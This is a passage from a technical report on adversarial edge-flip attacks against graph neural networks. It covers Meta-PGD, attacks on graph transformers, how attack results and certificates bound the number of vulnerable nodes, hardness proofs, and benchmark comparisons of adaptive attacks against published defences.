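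Mujkanovic and colleagues' own attack, Meta-PGD, keeps PGD's projection and sampling but replaces the ordinary gradient with Metattack's meta-gradient. In each round, the attacker retrains the surrogate on the relaxed graph and adjusts all the flip weights together. They found that this was often stronger than Metattack's greedy search, but it takes more care to run. They sometimes got better results by controlling the randomness in training or by starting from a graph produced by another attack, which suggests that the search can get stuck in poor solutions.

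Meta-PGD still needs the full matrix of weights. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes a version that applies the same principle to the random blocks of PR-BCD, so it can handle larger graphs.

### Graph transformers

PGD and similar attacks need a model that accepts fractional edges, such as an edge of strength 0.3. A GCN accepts them, but many newer models don't. Graph transformers let every node draw information directly from every other node, and get information about the edges mainly from extra inputs that describe each node's position in the graph. Graphormer, for example, has a learned vector for each possible degree and a learned number for each possible distance between two nodes. It has no vector for a degree of 3.2, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

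In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) solved this by attacking a smoothed copy of the model. The copy's output must match the original's on every real graph and change continuously between real graphs, and the copy must not take much more time or memory. For degrees, they mix the vectors for the two nearest whole numbers, so a node of degree 3.2 gets 80% of the vector for 3 and 20% of the vector for 4.

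Distances are harder, because even a very weak new edge would count as a shortcut if the attacker counted steps. Foth and colleagues give an edge of strength $s$ a length of $1/s$, so an edge of strength 0.1 has a length of 10. If two nodes are four steps apart, a new edge between them shortens the distance only once its strength exceeds 1/4. The drawback is that below this strength, the distance between these two nodes contributes nothing to the edge's gradient, which has to come from the degrees or from other pairs of nodes.

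They built such copies for five graph transformers and ran evasion attacks on the classification of nodes and of whole graphs. In some cases the transformers were even more fragile than older GNNs. On two sets of graphs that show how news stories spread, an attacker who could attach extra nodes halved the accuracy of some models by changing 2% of the edges. Training the transformers on attacked graphs made them considerably more robust, in some cases more robust than older GNNs.

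## Why a successful attack gives only a lower bound

Greedy attacks, PGD and PR-BCD all search for harmful edges, but none of them tries every graph in the threat set. A successful attack produces a graph that changes the model's prediction, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on that graph, regardless of how the attack found it. A failed attack doesn't prove that a node is robust, because a graph the attack never tried might have changed the prediction. The number of nodes successfully attacked is therefore a lower bound on the number of vulnerable nodes, as long as the experiment meets a few conditions.

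### Bounds from attacks and certificates

The worst-case margin of a node is its smallest margin on any graph in the threat set. An attack that ends with the graph $A^*$ shows that the worst-case margin is no larger than the margin on $A^*$. Many certificates work from the other side and calculate a number $L_v$ that the margin provably can't fall below:

$$L_v \le \min_{A' \in \Phi(A)} m_v(A') \le m_v(A^*).$$

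If the right-hand side is negative, the node is vulnerable. If $L_v$ is positive, no allowed change alters the prediction. Suppose an attack lowers a node's margin from 1.0 to 0.3, and a certificate proves that the margin can't fall below −0.2. The worst-case margin is between −0.2 and 0.3, so these bounds don't determine whether the node is vulnerable.

The same reasoning gives bounds on a count. Suppose an attack flips the predictions for $F$ of $n$ nodes, a certificate covers $C$ nodes, and $V$ is the unknown number of vulnerable nodes. Every flipped node is vulnerable and no certified node is, so

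$$F \le V \le n - C.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, $F = 420$ and $C = 350$, between 420 and 650 nodes are vulnerable, and 230 are undecided. Günnemann sorts nodes into the same three groups and points out that the undecided group exists only because attacks and certificates are imperfect. Each undecided node is either vulnerable or not, so a large undecided group is a sign of a weak attack or a loose certificate, and we learn little about the model from it. He also warns against counting a node as robust because an attack on it failed. Doing so here would give 580 robust nodes, when the true number could be as low as 350.

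Running another attack can only raise the lower bound. Suppose a new attack flips 390 nodes, 340 of which the old attack had already flipped. Together they flip 470 nodes, and the number of undecided nodes falls from 230 to 180. The new attack was weaker overall, but it still found 50 vulnerable nodes that the old one had missed. If $S_i$ is the set of nodes that attack $i$ flips, the combined bound is

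$$V \ge |S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_k|.$$

Günnemann therefore insists on testing a model with several strong attacks of different kinds. To save time, a researcher can run each further attack only on the nodes still undecided. Certificates combine in the same way. The inequality is also a useful check on the software. If an attack flips a certified node, either one of the programs has a bug or they used different rules.

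For accuracy, an attack gives an upper bound instead. Suppose the model classifies 850 of the 1,000 nodes correctly on the original graph, and 380 of the 420 flipped nodes are among them. Accuracy under attack is then 47%. A paper that reports this figure may overstate the model's robustness, because a better attack might flip some of the remaining 470 nodes. If 320 of the 350 certified nodes have correct predictions, robust accuracy is at least 32%. The difference of 15 percentage points comes from the 150 undecided nodes that the model originally classified correctly.

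### The number of possible attacks

The simplest way to remove the uncertainty would be to test every possible set of flips. The table shows how many sets there are for one target in the 2,810-paper version of Cora-ML, and how long it would take to test them all at a generous rate of a million graphs per second.

| Flips | Sets of direct flips | Time | Sets of flips anywhere | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
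| 1 | 2,809 | 0.003 seconds | 3.9 million | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 3.9 million | 4 seconds | 7.8 × 10¹² | 90 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10⁹ | 1 hour | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 325,000 years |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10¹² | 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 320 billion years |
| 5 | 1.45 × 10¹⁵ | 46 years | 8 × 10³⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ years |

With a budget of one direct flip, a program can try all 2,809 candidates for each of 1,000 targets in about three seconds. This exhaustive search determines whether each one is vulnerable, so $F = V$. The search is still practical with two direct flips, but with five it would take 46 years for a single target.

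With poisoning, each candidate also needs a training run. At one second per run, testing every single-edge flip in Cora-ML would take 46 days. Zügner and Günnemann put the number of possible attacks on the order of $N^{2\Delta}$ and call exhaustive search clearly infeasible.

### Hardness proofs and what they cover

For certain graph attacks, it is possible to find the exact worst case without checking every possible graph, much as a satnav finds the shortest route without checking every route. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) shows this for a model that scores each node from its own words and then averages the scores using personalised PageRank. The attacker works on a directed graph and may change only a limited number of outgoing edges at each node, but has no limit on the total. The number of possible graphs is exponential in the number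 of edges the attacker controls, yet Bojchevski and Günnemann can find the exact worst case for every node in polynomial time, so no node is left undecided for this model and threat set.

Adding a limit on the total number of changes makes their method inexact, and they prove that the underlying optimisation problem is hard. The problem is to choose edges that maximise a weighted sum of the nodes' PageRank scores. It includes an older problem called link building, in which the owner of a web page picks $k$ other pages to link to it so as to maximise its PageRank. Link building is W[1]-hard, so the more general problem is too. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, this means that no exact algorithm can keep the budget out of the exponent of $N$ in its running time, which is also why the running time of exhaustive search grows so quickly. Nor can any algorithm get within any chosen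 percentage of the best answer in time polynomial in both the graph's size and the accuracy demanded.

This proof doesn't quite cover an attack on one prediction. In link building, the random walker restarts at a node picked uniformly from the whole graph, but a node's prediction depends on a walker that always restarts at that node. Attacking one prediction is a special case of the general problem, and special cases can be easier to solve. The proof also concerns PageRank, so it doesn't apply directly to a GCN.

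In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any allowed set of edge changes can alter a given GNN's prediction for a single node. No known algorithm can therefore decide this in polynomial time for every input. The complementary problem, deciding whether the node is robust, is coNP-complete.

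Their proof turns a number puzzle into an attack. In the subset-sum problem, someone has a list of positive integers and a target, and wants to know whether some of the integers add up to exactly the target. Take the integers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11. Lu and colleagues would build a graph in which one node has four incoming edges, from nodes with the features 3, 5, 8 and −11. A small GNN adds up the features of the neighbours and takes the absolute value, which it can do with two ReLU units because

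$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

The model predicts class 1 if the result is below 1/2 and class 2 if it is above. At the start the sum is 5, so the model predicts class 2. To change the prediction, the attacker has to delete edges until the remaining features add up to exactly zero. Deleting the edge from the 5 works because the remaining features cancel (3 + 8 = 11). The budget is three deletions, so the attacker can't reach zero by deleting all four edges. An attack therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding attacks would also solve subset-sum quickly, and subset-sum is NP-complete.

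The GNN in this proof has two layers and stays the same for every puzzle, while the graph and its features vary. The proof also works if the GNN averages over neighbours instead of adding. For a GNN that takes the maximum over neighbours, Lu and colleagues need a three-layer model that grows with the puzzle, so their proof shows hardness only when the model varies along with the graph.

The proof uses a directed graph with specially chosen features, a GNN without the GCN's weighting by degree, and a budget that grows with the number of edges, so it doesn't show that it is hard to decide whether an attack on a particular paper in Cora-ML can succeed. Exact solvers settle many nodes when the model is small. But unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly, no fast program is guaranteed to find an attack whenever one exists, so better engineering alone will not turn a failed attack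 into a proof of robustness.

### A pair of flips that greedy search misses

Suppose a node has a margin of 1.0, the budget is two flips, and only the flips $a$, $b$ and $c$ are useful.

| Flips made | Drop in margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $b$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $c$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 1.2 | −0.2 |

A greedy attack makes flip $a$, which has by far the largest effect, and then adds $b$ or $c$. It ends with a margin of 0.5, so it fails. The node is still vulnerable, because $b$ and $c$ together lower the margin to −0.2. The scores in the table are exact, so inaccurate gradients did not cause the failure.

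A ReLU unit can produce these numbers. Suppose a hidden unit lowers the margin by its output, and its input is −1.2 before any flips. Flips $b$ and $c$ each raise that input by 1.1 and also lower the margin by 0.1 directly. If the attacker makes only one of them, the input is −0.1 and the unit outputs 0. If the attacker makes both, the input is 1.0 and the unit lowers the margin by another 1.0. Flip $a$ has no effect on this unit.

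Optimising all the flips together doesn't necessarily help. If PGD starts with all the weights at zero, the hidden unit is off, so the slopes are 0.4 for $a$ and 0.1 each for $b$ and $c$. The weight of $a$ soon reaches 1, and $b$ and $c$ share the rest of the budget at 0.5 each. The unit's input is then still −0.1, so the gradient doesn't reflect how well $b$ and $c$ work together. When PGD samples discrete graphs from the weights, every sample includes $a$, so it never tries flipping only $b$ and $c$.

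With a budget of three, greedy search would make all three flips and succeed, so an attacker who used it to find the smallest number of flips would report three when two are enough. Testing all three pairs would find the one that works here, but Cora-ML has 3.9 million pairs of direct flips, and another case may need a combination of three. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested pairs of flips and found that such interactions occur in practice.

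### Conditions for a valid count

A successful attack proves that a node is vulnerable only if the changed graph belongs to the threat set. An attack can follow stricter rules than the threat set requires. Nettack, for example, applies a degree test as well as a budget, so its successes also count for a threat set with the same budget and no degree test. But an attack with looser rules may produce graphs outside the threat set. In some of Bojchevski and Günnemann's experiments, the attacker could only delete edges, and in all of them it could not change the edges of a spanning tree (a set that keeps the graph connected). An attack that inserts an edge where only deletions are allowed, or deletes one from the tree, could change a certified prediction without contradicting the certificate. An attack result from one paper and a certified result from another can therefore go into the same inequality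 only if the attack obeys all the rules behind the certificate.

The changed prediction must also come from the victim model. If an attacker finds graphs that fool a surrogate on 500 nodes, and the victim's prediction changes on 420 of those nodes, $F$ is 420. The other 80 nodes may or may not be vulnerable. A success on PGD's relaxed graph doesn't count either, because that graph can contain fractional edges and a real graph can't.

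Certificates can also apply to a different model from the one attacked. Some, like the one Wang and colleagues used to choose targets, cover only a majority vote over predictions on randomly altered copies of the graph. If $F$ comes from attacks on an ordinary GCN and $C$ from such a vote, $F + C$ could exceed $n$ even when both counts are correct. These certificates also rely on random sampling, so they hold only with a chosen probability.

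Running the model once shows whether an evasion attack succeeded, but a poisoning result also depends on randomness in training. Suppose each of 1,000 nodes has a 5% chance of getting a different prediction when the model is retrained. Retraining once on the original graph would then produce about 50 apparent successes, so a count from a single training run isn't a valid lower bound.

Repeated runs on both graphs reduce this problem. For poisoning, a node could count as vulnerable if some allowed training graph makes the model misclassify it in more than half of all possible runs. Suppose the model misclassifies a node in nine of ten runs on the poisoned graph. If the true error rate were 50% or lower, nine or more errors would occur at most 1.1% of the time. That is strong evidence about one node, but testing 1,000 nodes this way could still produce up to 11 false successes on average. An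 attacker who tries several poisoned graphs and keeps the best one also needs fresh training runs for the final count, since that graph may have scored best by chance.

For a long time, the upper bound $n - C$ was unavailable for poisoning, because all the certificates that Günnemann surveyed assume fixed weights. A certificate for a trained model doesn't bound the damage an attacker could do by changing the graph before training.

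### One change for each node or one for all

A targeted attack may change the graph differently for each node, so $F$ adds up results from many graphs that never exist at the same time. Suppose 1,000 papers form 500 pairs, each joined by a single edge, and deleting that edge changes the model's predictions for both papers. With a budget of one flip, all 1,000 papers are vulnerable, but no single changed graph affects more than two of them. With a budget of five flips, a single changed graph can affect at most ten.

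Let $S$ be the largest number of predictions that one allowed graph can change. Writing $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, we have

$$S = \max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \sum_v \mathbf{1}[m_v(A') < 0] \;\le\; \sum_v \max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \mathbf{1}[m_v(A') < 0] = V.$$

If a global attack changes $G$ predictions with one graph, then $G \le S \le V \le n - C$. A global attack therefore also gives a lower bound on the number of vulnerable nodes, though usually a very loose one. But the per-node count $F$ is not a lower bound on $S$. If targeted attacks with five flips each succeed on 420 nodes, five flips may not be enough to cause all 420 errors at once. Combining the attacks might take up to 2,100 flips, and some of them could cancel out.

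Günnemann regards both counts as reasonable measures of different things. A fraudster who wants to disguise one account cares only about that account's prediction, so the per-node count suits a company that must stop such people one at a time. Someone who fears that a single batch of bad data will ruin many predictions needs $S$.

Per-node certificates are a poor guide to $S$ because they allow for a separate worst case at every node. Günnemann describes a method by Schuchardt and colleagues that instead certifies how many predictions stay the same under any one shared change. For a fixed budget, it can raise the number of guaranteed predictions by orders of magnitude. But it doesn't cover inserted edges, which make up most of the flips in many attacks.

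The same distinction applies to accuracy. Bojchevski and Günnemann note that the share of nodes with correct and certified predictions is only a lower bound on the model's worst-case overall accuracy, because the most harmful change can differ between nodes. A global attack gives an upper bound on that worst-case accuracy. In the example with the 500 pairs and a budget of five, a model that starts with every prediction correct has a per-node robust accuracy of 0%, but its accuracy on any one changed graph is at least 99%.

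### Changes that alter the true class

An attack may change the right answer as well as the prediction, although this report has so far counted every changed prediction against the model. If an attacker removes all of a paper's citations and connects it to papers on another topic, a reader who relied on the citations might change their mind too. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. An adversarial example is supposed to fool the model without changing the right answer. People can check this in images by looking, but for graphs even statistical tests like Nettack's don't settle the question. Gosch and colleagues point out that repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two edges could rewire an entire graph without changing any node's degree.

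They therefore count an attack as adversarial only if it also passes a test against a reference classifier $g$, which stands in for the truth. The model $f$ and $g$ must agree on the original graph, and altering the graph must change $f$'s prediction but not $g$'s. If the alteration instead changes $g$'s prediction but not $f$'s, they call the model over-robust at that node, because its prediction should have changed.

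A suitable $g$ is hard to find. Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs from known probabilities, so they could calculate the most likely class of any node. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes are connected with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't, which roughly matches Cora. Each node also has 21 numerical features drawn from a bell curve around the average for its class. A larger $K$ moves the two averages further apart, which makes the classes easier to distinguish by their features. At $K = 1$, the best possible classifier is right 68.4% of the time from the features alone and 91.7% of the time with the edges as well. At $K = 5$, it is right 99.3% of the time from the features alone, so the edges hardly matter. For each value of $K$, Gosch and colleagues made ten training graphs and added a new test node to each one 1,000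 times.

The evidence from each edge is easy to work out. If the classes are equally large, and a new node has $s$ edges to one class and $d$ to the other, the log-odds in favour of the first class are

$$\text{evidence from features} + (s - d)\,\ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)},$$

where $p = 0.0063$ and $q = 0.0015$. The logarithm is about 1.44. A typical node has three edges to its own class and one to the other, which gives 2.88, and at $K = 1$ its features add 0.5 on average. Inserting three edges to the other class takes away 4.32 and leaves −0.94, so the other class is now more likely. At $K = 3$ the features contribute 4.5 on average, and the attacker would need six insertions.

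Gosch and colleagues measured how often this happens when an attacker inserts edges to nodes of the other class. The table shows the percentage of test nodes whose most likely class changed.

| Inserted edges | $K = 1$ | $K = 2$ | $K = 3$ | $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
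| Node's degree | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Node's degree plus two | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The last row uses the same budget as the 2018 Nettack experiment. At $K = 1$, that budget can change the most likely class of almost every node. A model that never changed its prediction within this budget would ignore strong evidence.

The inequality $F \le V \le n - C$ still holds despite the objection, because it counts changed predictions whether or not they are mistakes. Counting only mistakes requires a stricter lower bound. Suppose the reference classifier also changed its answer on the graphs that flipped 120 of the 420 nodes. Those graphs don't show that the model made a mistake, though some other allowed graph might still fool it on the same nodes. The number of nodes where an attacker can cause a real mistake is then at least 300 and, as before, at most 650.

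Certificates can guarantee a prediction that ought to change, which makes them less reassuring. At $K = 1$, a model whose predictions were all robust to three flips would be wrong on 47% of the graphs that Gosch and colleagues built with three inserted edges. All the GNNs they tested were over-robust to some extent. With a budget equal to the node's degree and $K = 0.5$, an attack that linked each target to the most similar nodes of the other class showed that 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. Against Nettack the figure was 11.4%. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, lowered the 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing accuracy.

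We don't know $g$ for real graphs, so the evidence from them is indirect. Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML by linking each paper to similar papers from one other class. Among papers with a single citation, the median prediction stayed the same after more than ten added links. They suspect that the most resistant nodes are over-robust and that ordinary attacks succeed because of the least resistant ones.

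They also limit their own objection. The threat sets they studied contain genuine adversarial examples alongside graphs whose true class has changed, so attack results still expose real faults. If the attack is strong, ordinary robustness ranks models in the same order as the stricter definition, though a weak attack can change the order considerably. They also prove that for a newly added node, the best possible classifier is free of both faults under their definitions, so the right kind of robustness doesn't require giving up accuracy. Günnemann had made a milder version of the objection, writing that low robustness is expected, and sometimes desirable, when the budget is large.

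The strength of the objection depends on what the labels mean. The reference classifier gives the most likely class given the data, which isn't always the true class. If a fraudster buys links to honest customers, the most likely class of the account may change, but its owner is still a fraudster. Similarly, a paper on neural networks doesn't become a paper on databases if someone corrupts its citations, and a spurious edge in a gene network doesn't change what the gene does. In all these cases the new prediction is a real error, even if it is a reasonable inference from bad data. The objection is stronger when the edges help determine the label, as when a social network user joins a different community and the model's prediction should change.

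The objection applies less to attacks with one or two flips than to attacks that may replace a whole neighbourhood, but it still applies. At $K = 1$, a single insertion changed the most likely class of 9.1% of nodes. The evidence for these nodes was already nearly balanced, and a well-trained model is probably close to changing its prediction on them too. Among nodes whose prediction an attack changes with one edge, the share whose most likely class also changed could therefore be well above 9.1%.

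## How far attack results fall short of the worst case

Stronger attacks have shown that many published counts of vulnerable nodes are too low, especially for models with a defence, though nobody knows how many vulnerable nodes a typical attack misses.

### Seven defences and the attacks built against them

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it with a transferred attack, in which they compute the edge flips on an ordinary GCN and apply them to the defended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker takes the defence into account when choosing the flips. Mujkanovic and colleagues recount that researchers on image classification began to insist on adaptive attacks after one team bypassed ten methods for detecting attacks and another broke seven of nine defences.

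Mujkanovic and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on graphs. Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven, usually the most cited in each category.

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, then runs a GCN |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix |
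| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph along with the model's weights |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the data and rewards consistent predictions |
| GNNGuard | Filters out dissimilar neighbours in every layer |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions and gives uncertain features less weight |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with something close to a median |

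Wu and colleagues had tested the Jaccard-GCN filter against Nettack, with good results. But an attacker who knows about the filter can avoid the edge flips it would undo. Mujkanovic and colleagues got a first working attack in about half an hour.

SVD-GCN took three days. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which preserves broad patterns of connection and blurs out most individual edges. Nettack wastes its budget on edges that disappear in this step, and the gradient through the approximation is too unstable to use. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each flip would survive. If $v_1, \dots, v_r$ are the eigenvectors that the approximation keeps, the estimate for a flip between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

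$$W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ii} + P_{jj}\right), \qquad P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top.$$

Suppose $P_{ii}$ is 0.1 for an ordinary paper and 0.9 for a heavily cited one. An edge between two ordinary papers gets a weight of 0.1, so almost none of it would remain, while an edge from an ordinary paper to the heavily cited one gets 0.5. The attacker multiplies each flip by its weight during the search, then tests the chosen flips on the unmodified defence. Changing 2% of Cora-ML's edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

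Attacking ProGNN took more trial and error. The edge flips that PGD found worked only if ProGNN was trained with the same random seed as in the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several copies with different seeds and attacking a randomly chosen copy in each round.

The comparison of defences across budgets uses a curve of each defence's accuracy against the number of edge flips, taking the strongest attack result at each budget. For global attacks, a defence's score is the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. A score of 0% means the defence is no better than that network, and 100% means perfect accuracy. For targeted attacks, the score is the whole area under the curve.

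The adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with transferred attacks, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% is a relative drop in a score that covers many budgets, so it doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 40 points or that the number of vulnerable nodes rose by 40%.

Almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than their designers had reported. Mujkanovic and colleagues had tuned each defence to be more robust to adaptive attacks without losing accuracy on the clean graph, so poor tuning can't explain these results. But most of their evidence comes from Cora-ML and Citeseer, and they left out defences that train on attacked graphs.

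Different defences had different weaknesses. Inserting edges to high-degree nodes worked well against SVD-GCN, while deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. In 15 of 16 comparisons, edge changes designed for a model damaged it more than changes transferred from any other model. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their changed graphs as a minimum test for new defences but warn that passing it isn't enough. For example, SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had lacked the graphs designed to break it.

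Even an adaptive attack gives only a lower bound on vulnerability. Mujkanovic and colleagues did much more damage to SVD-GCN than its designers had with their own adaptive attack, even though the designers had allowed fractional edges. They also found stronger attacks on Soft-Median-GDC than the direct gradient attacks Geisler and colleagues had used. Another team might improve on their results. But with a budget of twice the node's degree, the targeted attacks flipped the predictions for virtually every target, so hardly any vulnerable nodes were left to find. The uncertainty is mostly about smaller budgets.

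### Seven attacks on the same models

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues allows a similar comparison of six published attacks and a simple baseline, with budgets of one to five flips. The published attacks are Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack. SGA searches only a small part of the graph around the target, and GOttack speeds up Nettack by considering only nodes with certain positions in the graph.

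The benchmark consists of 453,461 training runs, 354,501 to choose settings for the models and 98,960 to test the attacks. On most graphs, Ngo and colleagues used five random splits of the data with three runs each. In every run they attacked 50 correctly classified nodes: ten each with the highest degree, the lowest degree, the largest margins and the smallest margins, and ten chosen at random.

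The table shows the percentage of targets that an undefended GCN with fixed weights misclassified after a single flip. Squirrel and Chameleon are networks of Wikipedia pages. Linked pages in them tend to belong to different classes (heterophily), unlike linked nodes in the three citation networks. L¹D-RND is the simple baseline.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
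| Nettack | 29.6 | 28.1 | 33.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 34.5 | 29.6 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 23.5 | 34.3 | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 25.6 | 35.9 | 13.3 | 23.5 |
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 24.9 | 21.9 |

The six published attacks give similar results on the citation networks but not on Squirrel, where one flip changes 1.9% of predictions with Nettack and 69.9% with PR-BCD. Both figures are valid lower bounds on the worst case, but Nettack's is too low to be much use to a researcher who has run no other attack.

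The same reversal appears across all budgets and undefended models. Nettack's reputation comes from its results on citation networks, where its average rank among the seven attacks is 1.64. On the two Wikipedia networks, its average rank is 5.48, which is second to last. FGA's average rank improves from 3.10 on the citation networks to 1.92 on the Wikipedia networks, the best of the seven, and L¹D-RND moves from last place to an average rank of 2.33.

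It is not clear why Nettack fails on the Wikipedia networks. Its linear surrogate can't be the whole explanation, because SGA also uses one and flipped 52% of the targets on Squirrel. Greedy selection can't be the reason either, because an attack with a budget of one makes only one choice.

### GNNGuard's low error rates

Ngo and colleagues also ran the attacks on defended models. GNNGuard did best on the citation networks. With one flip, the seven attacks made it misclassify an average of 5.0% of targets when its weights were fixed and 5.9% after retraining. With five flips, the average was only 17.6%.

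These numbers don't establish that GNNGuard is robust, because Ngo and colleagues did not build an attack against it. They wanted to model a practical situation in which neither side knows the other's method, so they left out attacks designed around each defence. The attackers picked their flips on an undefended GCN or a linear version of it. Such attacks tend to link papers with dissimilar features, which are the edges GNNGuard removes. The 5.0% therefore measures how well GNNGuard copes with attackers who don't know about it.

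An attacker who knew about the filter could look for a paper from another class that is similar enough to pass, or delete a helpful edge instead of adding a harmful one. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deletions work well against GNNGuard. After their adaptive attacks, GNNGuard was not among the defences that kept a clear advantage over a GCN.

The results for the baseline, L¹D-RND, also suggest that the other attacks missed some damaging edge changes. L¹D-RND uses no gradients or surrogate model. It adds or deletes an edge at the target with equal probability. To add an edge, it randomly samples nodes and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To delete an edge, it samples the target's neighbours and disconnects the one whose immediate surroundings have the largest total of feature values. On PubMed, one such flip made GNNGuard misclassify 6.5% of targets, compared with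 2.9% for Nettack.

Across the citation networks, L¹D-RND was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 defended evasion settings and 18 of 45 defended poisoning settings. Against GRAND, it was strongest in 26 of 30 settings. It was usually the weakest attack on undefended models, so these results reflect the other attacks' poor transfer to defended models more than its own strength. L¹D-RND links the target to high-degree nodes, which resembles what worked against SVD-GCN. This may be why it came second against GARNET, a newer defence that, like SVD-GCN, rebuilds the graph from its strongest patterns.

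Ngo and colleagues tested an adaptive version of PR-BCD on two defences, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN (the RGCN of the earlier table). They found only marginal differences from the transferred version, although the gap reached almost nine points in one setting. Neither defence works mainly by deleting dissimilar edges, and RobustGCN was the weakest defence on the citation networks, so transferred flips already worked well on it. The differences may therefore not be as small for GNNGuard.

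For a single direct flip, exhaustive search would settle the question. It would take about 135,000 runs of GNNGuard for 50 targets on Cora.

Retraining adds a different uncertainty to the results for defended models. RUNG, a defence that reduces the influence of edges between very different nodes, performed best on the Wikipedia networks. On Squirrel, one flip by FGA made it misclassify 1.9% of targets with fixed weights and 20.5% after retraining on the changed graph. The rate rose by at least five percentage points for every attack, even Nettack, which made RUNG misclassify only 0.3% of targets with fixed weights. Ngo and colleagues retrained only once per changed graph, so some of the rise may come from the randomness of training rather than the attack.

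### The Chameleon result

On Chameleon, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was zero for every attack and every budget. Linked pages in this network have dissimilar features, so GNNGuard removed all the edges. It then classified each page using only that page's own features, so the attackers' edge flips had no effect.

GNNGuard's predictions are immune to edge flips if it would delete any edge that an attacker could insert. But if some pairs of pages are similar enough to pass its filter, an adaptive attacker might still be able to change them. We can't determine which is the case from seven failed attacks, but we could by inspecting the filter.

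A model with this kind of immunity may also be less accurate, which the misclassification rate doesn't show because Ngo and colleagues attacked only nodes that the model had classified correctly. Suppose one model classifies 800 of 1,000 nodes correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 5% of those, leaving 760. Another model ignores the edges, classifies 500 correctly and never changes a prediction. The second model has a misclassification rate of 0%, but the first still classifies 260 more nodes correctly under attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues' score for global attacks avoids this problem, since a model that does no better than a network without edges scores zero.

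### Why attacks miss vulnerable nodes

A mismatch between the surrogate and the victim is one cause. In the benchmark, PR-BCD chose its flips on a GCN. When the victim was also a GCN, PR-BCD changed 53.9% of its predictions with two flips on Cora, compared with 49.6% for Nettack. When the victim was GraphSAGE, another common GNN, PR-BCD changed only 35.5% and Nettack 41.9%. A defence can make the mismatch much worse, because it may undo the flips that looked best on the surrogate.

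Attacking the victim directly removes the mismatch between surrogate and victim, but can leave the attacker with poor gradients. If a defence filters out an edge, the gradient for that edge is zero, even if a slightly different flip would have passed the filter. In SVD-GCN, the gradient is nonzero but too unstable to follow. In such cases, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced or switched off the troublesome part of the defence during the search, then restored it for the final test. They also found that training Metattack's surrogate with Adam, a popular optimiser, could make the attack weaker than training it with plain gradient descent.

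When the budget allows more than one flip, greedy search can also miss flips that work only together, as in the earlier example with flips $b$ and $c$.

Limited computing power is the remaining cause, and it matters most on large graphs. Ngo and colleagues allowed up to 120 hours per experiment. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, only SGA, PR-BCD and L¹D-RND finished, and only against a GCN and GraphSAGE. FGA and PGD ran out of memory. Nettack needed about 21 minutes to find one flip for one target, or more than 17 hours to find one flip for each of 50 targets.

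The three attacks that finished had very different success rates. With one flip and fixed weights, SGA made the GCN misclassify 36.7% of targets, PR-BCD 23.3% and L¹D-RND 16.0%. With five flips, SGA reached 58.7% and PR-BCD 39.3%. The GCN would have looked considerably more robust if SGA had also been too slow to finish.

### Checking attacks without gradients

Greedy Brute Force, a targeted attack by Mujkanovic and colleagues, uses neither a surrogate model nor gradients. It runs the victim model once for every possible edge flip at the target or one of its neighbours, makes the most harmful flip, and repeats the search. This takes on the order of $\Delta \cdot n \cdot d$ runs, where $\Delta$ is the number of flips, $n$ is the number of nodes and $d$ is the target's degree. For a paper with five neighbours in Cora-ML, that is roughly 17,000 runs per flip.

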